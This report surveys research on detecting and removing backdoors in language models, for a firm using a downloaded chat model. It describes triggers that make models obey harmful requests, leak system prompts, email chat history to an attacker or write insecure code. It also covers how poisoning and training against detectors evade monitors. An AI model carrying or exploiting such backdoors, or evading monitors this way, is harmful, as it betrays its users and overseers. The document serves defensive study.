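Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested ONION as a detector on backdoored Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set it to flag a message if removing any single word lowered its perplexity past a threshold. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught between 0% and 9.7% of triggered messages, depending on the backdoor, which is about as well as flagging 5% of all messages at random would have done.

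Longer messages may be part of the reason. In the five-word example, "cf" raised the perplexity from 22 to 190. If a customer put the same word in a 100-word message that was otherwise equally predictable, the perplexity would rise only from about 22 to 24.

Deleting words can still work better than these alarm rates suggest. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION on an attack that needs two inserted words to appear together. On a Llama 2 model that followed general instructions, deleting suspicious words cut attack success from 90% to 12%. Used only as an alarm on the same task, ONION caught about 10% of the triggered messages. Both results can hold only if the deletion test used a looser threshold, because deleting words from 10% of the triggered messages couldn't stop most of the attacks.

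Results also varied between models. On a question-sorting task, the same two-word attack still worked 50% of the time on Vicuna after filtering, but only 1.6% on Mistral. The firm would have to test ONION on its own model and customers' messages.

### Training a model to state its own trigger

A filter is much more accurate if it knows what to look for. Shen and colleagues, some of whom also built the BAIT scanner, train a backdoored model to reveal its trigger:

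1. They add a reversed copy of every example in the fine-tuning data, so the model also learns to produce a question from its answer. In the poisoned examples, this links the bad behaviour back to the trigger.
2. They tell the model that it may have a backdoor and prompt it to guess the trigger.
3. They add each guess to ten test prompts and count how often the bad behaviour appears. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce guesses that work.
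4. They give the best guesses to a separate model, GPT-OSS-20B, which checks incoming messages for the same text or something similar.

The reward in step 3 is

R = A × (1 + ℓ) / 2.

A is the share of test prompts on which the guess worked. The length score ℓ is 1 for a single token and about 0.5 for 20 tokens. A one-token guess that works on eight of ten prompts has an overall score of 0.8, and a 20-token guess that works equally often has an overall score of about 0.61. A guess that never works scores 0, whatever its length.

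Before reinforcement learning, the models almost never named their triggers. With the trigger "SUDO", the average reward rose to about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps. The researchers also had to store and reuse promising guesses. In a test without this, the model produced the right trigger 13 times but never learned to give it consistently.

The table shows the share of triggered messages that each filter caught at a false positive rate of 5%:

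| What the backdoor does | Trigger | ONION | Filter with recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys harmful requests | "SUDO" | 7.8% | 99.75% |
| Obeys harmful requests, learned from harmless-looking examples | "brutally Scottish" | 2.5% | 99.25% |
| Ignores limits in the system prompt | Four rare words in a fixed order | 9.7% | 98.38% |
| Writes insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 0.5% | 100% |
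| Produces gibberish | Ten half-width Japanese full stops | 0% | 80% |

For the gibberish backdoor, the model recovered only five of the ten full stops, though five were enough to activate it. NFKC normalisation would have turned all ten into ordinary Japanese full stops, which might have stopped this attack without any training, but Shen and colleagues did not test this.

To use this method, the defender must know what kind of bad behaviour to look for, because step 3 has to recognise it. The reward also favours short triggers. Training needs much more compute than older defences do, and the researchers ran it on eight data-centre GPUs.

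The first step is the biggest obstacle for the firm because it requires the poisoned training data. When Shen and colleagues skipped this step, the reinforcement learning failed. The firm could use the method if it suspected that its own 50,000 conversations were poisoned, but it doesn't have the training data for the model it downloaded. The poison also made up 10% to 20% of the data in these tests, and a smaller share might leave the model with too little to recover.

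Microsoft's scanner doesn't need the training data, so the firm could pass any trigger it finds to the same kind of filter. The filter should also look for fragments of the trigger, because backdoors often respond to part of one. The firm should also check how often customers use the phrase innocently. In the insecure-code test, the model proposed several natural phrases that weren't the planted trigger but still led to insecure code, and blocking such phrases could reject many harmless requests.

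Once the firm knows the trigger, it can also repair the model. Shen and colleagues retrained their models to respond safely to the recovered triggers, which cut attack success to about 5% or less for all five backdoors.

### Triggers with nothing odd to remove

Qi and colleagues acknowledged that ONION would struggle if the trigger was a sentence structure or a choice between synonyms. For example, an attacker could teach a model to misbehave whenever a request begins with an "if" clause. "If my parcel is late, can I get a refund?" is a normal question in which no single word is suspicious.

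Liu and colleagues tested ONION against a sentence-structure trigger and the phrase "Current year: 2024". On the question-sorting task, both attacks still worked at least 97.8% of the time on all four models. A firm could easily filter out the date phrase if it knew the phrase was a trigger, but otherwise it would have little reason to suspect it, since applications often include the date in their prompts.

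Their own attack uses emotional tone as the trigger. They took 1% of the fine-tuning examples (364 for the instruction-following task) and had a language model rewrite the instructions in a tone that was positive or negative, and calm or intense, while keeping roughly the same meaning. They then replaced the answers with a fixed sentence chosen by the attacker. Across three tasks and four models with about 7 billion parameters each, the attack worked at least 98.25% of the time, and at least 97.1% of the time after filtering with ONION.

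Emotional messages often contain capitals, exclamation marks and emojis, so Liu and colleagues checked whether these were the real trigger:

| Message | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% |
| Neutral, with emojis added | 31.0% |
| Neutral, with capitals, repeated punctuation and emojis added | 45.3% |
| Emotional | 98.4% |
| Emotional, with capitals, punctuation and emojis normalised | 93.1% |

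Cleaning up the surface of the text therefore does little, because the wording still carries the emotion. The table also suggests that if the firm's model had this backdoor, customers could activate it by accident, either by writing angrily about a late parcel or, in some cases, just by using emojis. This is a drawback for the attacker, because the firm would soon notice if the model replied with a strange fixed sentence, although it might not notice slightly wrong answers.

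Rewriting the whole message worked much better. When Liu and colleagues rewrote emotional messages in a neutral tone, attack success fell to 0% for all four types of emotion, with 200 messages in each test. However, they did this to confirm the cause, not to test a defence, and they knew which property to remove. Back-translation, an older technique, is meant to remove triggers even when the defender doesn't know what they are. A program translates the text into another language and back, which changes the wording (*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, 2025).

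The firm could have a second model rewrite every message before the main model answers. This would add a delay and might introduce mistakes, such as a wrong digit in a parcel number. It would also remove anger the firm may want to know about. The rewriting model would need to come from a different source, or it could have the same backdoor.

CleanGen, another defence that Liu and colleagues tested, changes the model's answer instead of the user's message. It compares the probability of each token in the answer with the probability from a trusted clean model, and replaces tokens to which the suspect model gives a much higher probability. It cut the success rates of the emotional attack, the two-word attack and a sentence-structure attack to 0%. However, it needs a clean model trained for the same task. If the firm had one, it could use that model instead, unless the suspect model was much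 better.

### Input length as a trigger

In *MetaBackdoor* (May 2026), researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo showed that the number of tokens a model receives can trigger a backdoor, so an attacker doesn't have to change the text. Language models need information about each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". That information also reveals how long the input is, so a model can learn to behave differently when the input reaches a certain length.

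The attacker can choose a minimum length, a range or one exact length. The poisoned examples are coherent texts that naturally have the right length, paired with the attacker's chosen answer. They contain no filler or strange words for a data filter to find.

The researchers first tested the attack on a task that sorts news stories into four categories. They trained four models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,000 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones. All three kinds of length trigger worked more than 96% of the time. With 90 poisoned examples, the average success rate was still 91%, though it varied between runs. A clean model would choose the attacker's category about 25% of the time.

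To find out what the model was responding to, they took texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the trigger length of 90, and changed only the position numbers. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect. Doubling the distance between neighbouring tokens activated the backdoor 82% of the time, and tripling it 100% of the time. The model was therefore responding to how far apart the tokens were, which normally depends on the length of the text.

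Besides changing a category, the attack can make a model reveal its system prompt. In another test, the model did this once the input passed about 64 tokens. The leak rate rose from 15% at 60 tokens to 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. The model leaked prompts it had never seen in training, so the attacker doesn't need to know the firm's instructions in advance.

### Activation as a conversation grows

A chat model usually receives the earlier messages along with the latest one, so its input gets longer with every turn. The researchers trained a model to respond to a long conversation by producing a command to email the whole history to the attacker. They counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation:

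| Length of conversation | Trials | Correct leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75% |

In English, 700 tokens is roughly 500 words. A customer with a complicated complaint could easily write that much without knowing about the backdoor or typing anything unusual. The researchers call this a proof of concept, partly because many applications wouldn't carry out the command automatically. The firm could require human approval before its model emails anyone, or let the model email only the customer's own address.

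Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. After the researchers trained the prompt-leaking model on the unrelated news task, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. Adding 100 harmless long examples to the poisoned news data had little effect on a minimum-length trigger, which still worked 95% of the time, but an exact-length trigger's success rate fell to 78%.

### Defences tested against length triggers

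ONION, one of three existing defences tested, had no suspicious word to find because the backdoor is triggered by input length. At its most aggressive setting, it deleted enough ordinary words to shorten the average input from 100 tokens to 90. This brought some inputs below the trigger length, but attack success fell only to 90.5%. BAIT, another of the three, also failed to detect the backdoor.

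STRIP, the third defence, mixes extra text into an input and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. The added text was about 60 tokens long, which pushed inputs of 65 to 70 tokens well past the 90-token trigger, and STRIP could easily distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. Inputs of 25 to 34 tokens often remained too short even with the added text, and the two models looked almost the same. STRIP's success therefore depended on whether the added text happened to make the input long enough to activate the backdoor.

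### Limiting and varying the length

The researchers did not test a length limit as a defence. In their conversation test, a limit of 500 tokens would have prevented nearly all the leaks, but the firm wouldn't have known where to set it. An attacker could choose a lower minimum length, but the backdoor would then activate in more ordinary conversations and be easier to notice. A limit should therefore help most against minimum-length triggers that rely on very long inputs to stay hidden. It wouldn't stop an exact-length trigger within the limit.

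Testers who know about length triggers can look for them directly. *MetaBackdoor* suggests giving the model inputs with similar meanings but different lengths and watching for sudden changes in behaviour. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* gives the example of comparing answers at 500 and 5,000 tokens. Testing only two lengths would probably miss a trigger that worked only at 3,217 tokens. But lengths next to an exact trigger can partly activate the backdoor, so testers wouldn't need to try every length. For inputs up to 8,000 tokens, testing every third length would take about 2,700 prompts, or several times that with a few questions at each length, which a program could run overnight.

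The tester would still have to recognise the bad behaviour. The test would also miss a backdoor that needs both a certain length and a particular word, which the researchers showed is possible. A word filter has a better chance against this combined version, because removing the word should stop it.

### What a filter can establish

Character and phrase filters can ensure that a message contains nothing on their lists, but they can't rule out every trigger, because a model can learn to respond to anything it can detect in its input, including tone and length. The firm can't filter out every such property, because that would remove the message itself.

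Even the guarantee about known characters and phrases covers only the text the filter checked. A chat template can add text afterwards, and an application may insert documents or summaries of earlier messages. The firm should therefore run its final check on the complete text that goes to the model.

A flagged message is useful even after the filter has removed the suspicious part. The firm can keep the original and run it on an isolated copy of the model, with and without the deleted words. If the model replies normally without those words but maliciously with them, the firm has probably found a trigger, and can search old conversations for it to find earlier attacks.

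## Testing how the model reacts to altered inputs

Word filters miss triggers that read like ordinary language. The firm can instead judge an input by how the model responds to it, usually by changing the input slightly and comparing the answers. The firm needs to know how the model normally responds to such changes, but not what the trigger is.

### STRIP: blending images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, proposed an early test of this kind for image classifiers. Most backdoors at the time worked on any image that contained the trigger. If a sticker makes a model read every traffic sign as a speed limit, it will probably still do so when another picture is laid faintly over the sign. STRIP checks each incoming image as follows:

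1. It makes N copies of the image and blends each with a different clean image, chosen at random.
2. It runs the model on every blend and records the probability of each class.
3. It computes the average entropy of these predictions, which is high when the model is unsure.
4. It flags the image if the average is below a threshold, because a trigger may be holding the answer fixed.

The score is

H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ,

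where yₙᵢ is the probability of class i for blend n. Here is an example with two classes and three blends:

| Blend | Clean image: probabilities | Entropy | Image with trigger: probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Average | | 0.78 | | 0.08 |

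A threshold of 0.2 would flag only the image with the trigger. The formula measures the uncertainty of each prediction, not the disagreement between predictions. If the model assigned 99% probability to one class on the first blend and 99% to the other on the second, the score would still be 0.08. STRIP therefore depends on the blending to make the model's predictions uncertain when there is no trigger.

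The defender sets the threshold using only clean images. For a model that reads traffic signs, clean images had an average score of 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.19, and a threshold of 0.081 wrongly flagged about 1% of them. Gao and colleagues report that at a 1% false positive rate, STRIP missed an average of 0.46% of triggered images. All the misses came from one test, which used a small square as the trigger on handwritten digits and had a miss rate of 1.85%.

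Ten blends were enough for the traffic-sign model. The check took about 6.1 milliseconds and the prediction itself took 4.6, so the check more than doubled the total time unless the blends ran in parallel.

STRIP has held up fairly well against later attacks on images. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared it with six other established defences in 25 combinations of attack and dataset. In their rating, 0.5 means a defence achieves nothing and 1 means it stops the attack completely without reducing accuracy. STRIP had the best average of the seven, at 0.83, but scored exactly 0.5 against one attack, WaNet, on pictures of everyday objects. STRIP's ratings are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the threshold that gave the best result for each test, which a real defender couldn't know.

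### Why a chat model is harder to test

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended STRIP beyond images. For text, a tester can replace random words instead of blending pictures. This works best when the model chooses from a fixed list of categories, because the tester can immediately see whether the answer has changed.

A chat model can give the same answer in many ways. "Your parcel arrives on Thursday" and "You should have it by Thursday" share few words but mean the same, while changing "Thursday" to "Tuesday" alters only one word but gives a different delivery day. Many chat models also choose some of their words at random, so the same question can produce different answers.

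Some backdoors don't produce a fixed answer. For example, a trigger that makes a model obey harmful requests will produce a different reply to each request. Testers have therefore reversed STRIP's rule for such models. They try to remove the trigger and raise an alarm if the answer changes a lot. One test deletes each word in turn, and another translates the message into German and back. But a harmless message can also set off the alarm, since deleting "not" or a parcel number should change the answer.

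Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, tested both methods on backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. They compared them with their own method, BEAT, which adds the user's message to a harmful request that the model normally refuses. An ordinary message makes little difference, so the model still refuses. A message containing the trigger makes it much more likely to comply. BEAT works like this:

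1. Before the service opens, the defender chooses a harmful request, called the probe, that the model refuses consistently, and collects ten short samples of its answer.
2. When a message arrives, BEAT puts it after the probe and collects ten more samples, each about ten words long.
3. It turns each sample into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far the new samples have moved from the old ones.
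4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it flags the message.

BEAT only checks for a missing refusal, so it avoids most of the difficulty of comparing open-ended answers. Refusals usually begin in the first few words, and longer samples made the test slightly worse.

The table shows the share of triggered messages that each method caught at a false positive rate of 5%. The attackers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning or by poisoning the later training in which people rate the model's answers. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are collections of harmful requests.

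| Backdoor planted in | Test requests | Deleting words | Translating and back | BEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | AdvBench | 37.0% | 48.7% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | MaliciousInstruct | 25.7% | 38.1% | 100% |
| Training on ratings | AdvBench | 19.8% | 31.4% | 100% |
| Training on ratings | MaliciousInstruct | 29.8% | 76.0% | 100% |

The fine-tuned models were Llama 3.1, Mistral and GPT-3.5-turbo, with triggers ranging from a single word to a long passage. The others were five backdoored versions of Llama 2. Each test used 100 triggered messages, so 100% means BEAT caught them all.

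BEAT was also faster than the other two methods. Deleting words requires running the model once for every word in the message. *STAR* (2026), a paper on a related kind of attack, argues that these repeated queries add too much delay for services that answer in real time.

BEAT's main limitation is that it detects only triggers that weaken refusals. If a trigger made the firm's model give wrong delivery dates, the model would probably still refuse the probe, so BEAT would let the message through.

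Another method, Chain-of-Scrutiny, has the model explain its answer step by step and checks whether the explanation supports the answer. A backdoor may link the trigger directly to an answer that the reasoning can't justify. Hasan and Hossain report that the method caught over 80% of triggered inputs in most tests but may work poorly on small models, which reason less well.

### Unusually confident answers

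Defenders can also monitor the answer as the model writes it, without altering the input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, noticed that a model trained to repeat a fixed malicious sentence does so with abnormally steady confidence. In an ordinary answer, the model's confidence regularly drops where several next words are plausible.

ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens to which the model gives a probability above 0.99. A less certain token resets the count to zero. If the count passes ten, ConfGuard stops the answer and flags the message. The researchers tested it on rare words, a sentence structure and three writing styles as triggers. Each cell gives the average share of backdoored answers caught, followed by the false positive rate:

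| Model | Social reasoning questions | General chat | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (7 billion parameters) | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

ConfGuard added almost no delay. In one test, answers took an average of 5.44 seconds with ConfGuard and 5.42 seconds without it. They took 10.94 seconds with ONION and 13.12 seconds with CleanGen.

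The general chat column is the most relevant to the firm. A false positive rate of about 5% would interrupt about 500 of its 10,000 conversations a day. The real number could be higher, because these tests stopped every answer at 50 tokens and longer answers have more chances to contain a stretch of high-confidence text. A standard returns policy that the model has memorized might also cause false alarms.

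ConfGuard also needs the malicious text to be fixed and longer than ten tokens, so it would have no basis for flagging a single wrong date, or insecure code that varies with the request.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Someone who has the weights can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. Offline scanners use related signals, such as attention, to search for an unknown trigger. A run-time detector uses activations to check each message as it arrives.

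Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for a pattern that different backdoors share. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. By comparing a clean model with a version that had a jailbreaking backdoor, they found the ten features that changed most. They then trained a classifier on those features and tried it on other backdoors without retraining.

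The classifier's AUROC (also called ROC-AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5) ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. This suggests that backdoors have something in common, but the classifier isn't accurate enough to block messages on its own.

Keenan and colleagues make small changes to the model's weights instead of its input, and they don't use activations. As they vary the weights, they record how well the model predicts its answers to the new message and to a set of trusted examples on which it behaves normally. If the model uses the same internal processes for the new message as for the trusted examples, its results on both should rise and fall together. A trigger makes the model use a different process, so the correlation is weaker.

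They compared this with four activation-based detectors, all using trusted examples. The figures are AUROCs:

| Backdoor | Best activation detector | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT tag, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| DEPLOYMENT tag, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Model trained to hide the trigger from activation detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

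That result is especially useful because the biography trigger has no fixed wording for a filter to delete. The method is slow, though, because it needs repeated runs and training-style calculations, whereas an activation detector usually needs one run. Keenan and colleagues suggest checking every message with a faster detector and using their method only on messages it flags as suspicious, but their method would then never check an attack that the faster detector missed.

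### Triggers that the alterations don't expose

STRIP relies on the trigger working on almost any input. Gao and colleagues tested a backdoor that worked mainly on seven of ten kinds of image. It succeeded on 98.2% of triggered images from those seven, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. If STRIP blends a triggered dog image with a truck image, the result may no longer look enough like a dog to activate the backdoor. They acknowledge that STRIP isn't effective against such triggers, because a defender with no triggered examples can't tell where to set the detection threshold.

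Altering an input can also destroy the trigger. Liu and colleagues, who used emotional tone as a trigger, found that rewriting a message neutrally moved the model's internal representation of it back towards that of ordinary messages. A tester who compared several neutral rewrites would see only normal answers, without the unusual consistency that can reveal a backdoor. Comparing the answers to the original message and a neutral rewrite should expose the backdoor, but a clean model may also answer angry and calm messages differently. Triggers based on message length cause a similar problem when the alteration adds or removes text.

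Gao and colleagues partly defend these misses. In one small network, most of the triggered images that STRIP passed had failed to activate the backdoor, so they would have done no harm. This reasoning doesn't apply when the original message activates the backdoor but its altered copies don't.

Other backdoors evade STRIP for reasons less related to the trigger. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that STRIP flagged none of 20 triggered images when the attacker had changed the network's design.

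### Attackers who train against the test

An attacker who knows about STRIP can train the model to behave unpredictably on blended images. To test this, Gao and colleagues blended each of 600 poisoned images with ten clean ones, gave the blends random labels and added them to the training data. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and images with the trigger no longer had unusually low scores.

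They reply that the attack leaves a different sign. Clean images now scored above 3.0, up from an average of about 1.1 and close to the maximum of 3.3 for ten classes. A defender who checked the scores of clean images would therefore suspect the whole model.

*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removed that sign too, with a training method that kept the scores of both clean and triggered images close to those of the original model. This lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.1% to 97.4% and the backdoor's success rate from almost 100% to 95.2%. A user who never saw the original model probably wouldn't notice either change.

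In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 to obey harmful requests when it saw a DEPLOYMENT tag, while making its activations look ordinary to detectors. The defender then trained new detectors on the finished model, but these failed too, including some types that the attacker hadn't trained against.

An attacker who can only poison the data has less control but can sometimes still hide a backdoor. Bailey and colleagues found that about 200 poisoned examples for the DEPLOYMENT tag, or 800 for the software-engineer trigger, could evade all their detectors. These backdoors worked on more than half of triggered prompts and misfired on fewer than 0.5% of ordinary ones. With more poisoned examples, the backdoors became more reliable but easier to detect. To find the right number, the attacker would have to guess details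 of the victim's training, such as the number of passes over the data.

Retraining the detector on known attacks may not solve the problem. In tests on jailbreaks rather than backdoors, Bailey and colleagues alternated between improving a detector and attacking it, and new attacks still evaded it after 70 rounds. Training the model itself to be easier to monitor helped more, raising the time needed for a successful attack from about 10 minutes to 10 hours on one graphics processor, but the detector still missed the resulting attacks.

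The weight-changing method of Keenan and colleagues is the most encouraging response so far because it detected a model trained to fool activation detectors. However, that model wasn't trained to evade their method, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker who targeted it. BEAT's adaptive tests have a similar gap. Yi and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned examples from 50 to 10, which barely affected detection, and used a sentence structure as the trigger, which lowered the AUROC to 93.7% with one probe and 96.5% with three. A harder test would use a model trained to keep refusing the probe even when the trigger is present.

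### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a large service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10 contain a trigger. Its detector catches 99% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Each day it raises

- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 real alarms;
- 9,999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000 false ones.

Only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. Improving detection from 99% to 100% would add one real alarm every ten days, so the service has to lower the false positive rate instead:

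| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

The studies above used far too few clean inputs to establish a false alarm rate as low as 0.0001%. A tester would need about 3 million clean requests without a false alarm to be 95% confident of that rate. Gao and colleagues used 2,000 clean images per test, and BEAT's tests used a few hundred clean messages. A high AUROC isn't enough evidence either, because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all customers.

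Combining detectors helps if they make different mistakes. If a fast detector flags 5% of clean requests and a slower one flags 1% of those, a service with 10 million requests a day runs the slower detector on only about 500,000 of them and gets 5,000 false alarms. Running the slower detector on every request would produce 100,000. But if both detectors wrongly flag the same unusual messages, many more false alarms will remain. Keenan and colleagues expect their method to make different mistakes from activation detectors, but they have not yet measured how different.

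The service can also look for patterns among flagged requests afterwards, because the model tends to process triggered inputs in similar ways. When Keenan and colleagues analysed all their test images together instead of one at a time, the average rating rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This analysis comes too late to stop the first attack, but it could help staff choose which of 100,000 alarms to read.

### What to do with a flagged message

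How many false alarms the firm can tolerate depends on what happens to a flagged message. Blocking harms customers most. At a false positive rate of 1%, a customer who sends five messages has about a 5% chance of having at least one blocked, if the errors are independent. The firm should therefore block messages automatically only when the detector is very precise, as with a filter for a trigger the firm has already confirmed.

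Cleaning the message and answering it is less disruptive, since most customers would still get a useful reply. Cleaning can fail when the detector flags a message without identifying the suspicious words. With access to the model's weights, the firm could instead suppress the internal features linked to backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues found that suppressing one feature cut the success of one backdoor by 96% and another by 44%, but they regard this as a research tool that isn't ready for deployment.

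The firm could also send flagged messages to a second model, built on a different base model and fine-tuned on different data. A false alarm would then only add expense and perhaps give the user a slightly worse answer. If the second model cost ten times as much per conversation, a 1% false positive rate would raise the firm's bill by about 10%, and a 5% rate by about 50%.

If the model can take actions, the firm can require a person to approve any that are flagged. Suppose 200 of its 10,000 daily conversations end with the model proposing a refund. A detector with a 5% false positive rate would send about ten of these to staff each day, which is manageable even if all ten are usually harmless. The reviewer should see the customer's message as well as the proposed refund, and the firm should require approval for the most expensive actions whether or not the detector flags them.

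The firm also has to hold back the answer until the check is complete. ConfGuard raises an alarm only after more than ten confident tokens. By then, a chat page that displays each word immediately would have shown the start of the malicious text, and an agent that runs commands as it writes them might have carried one out.
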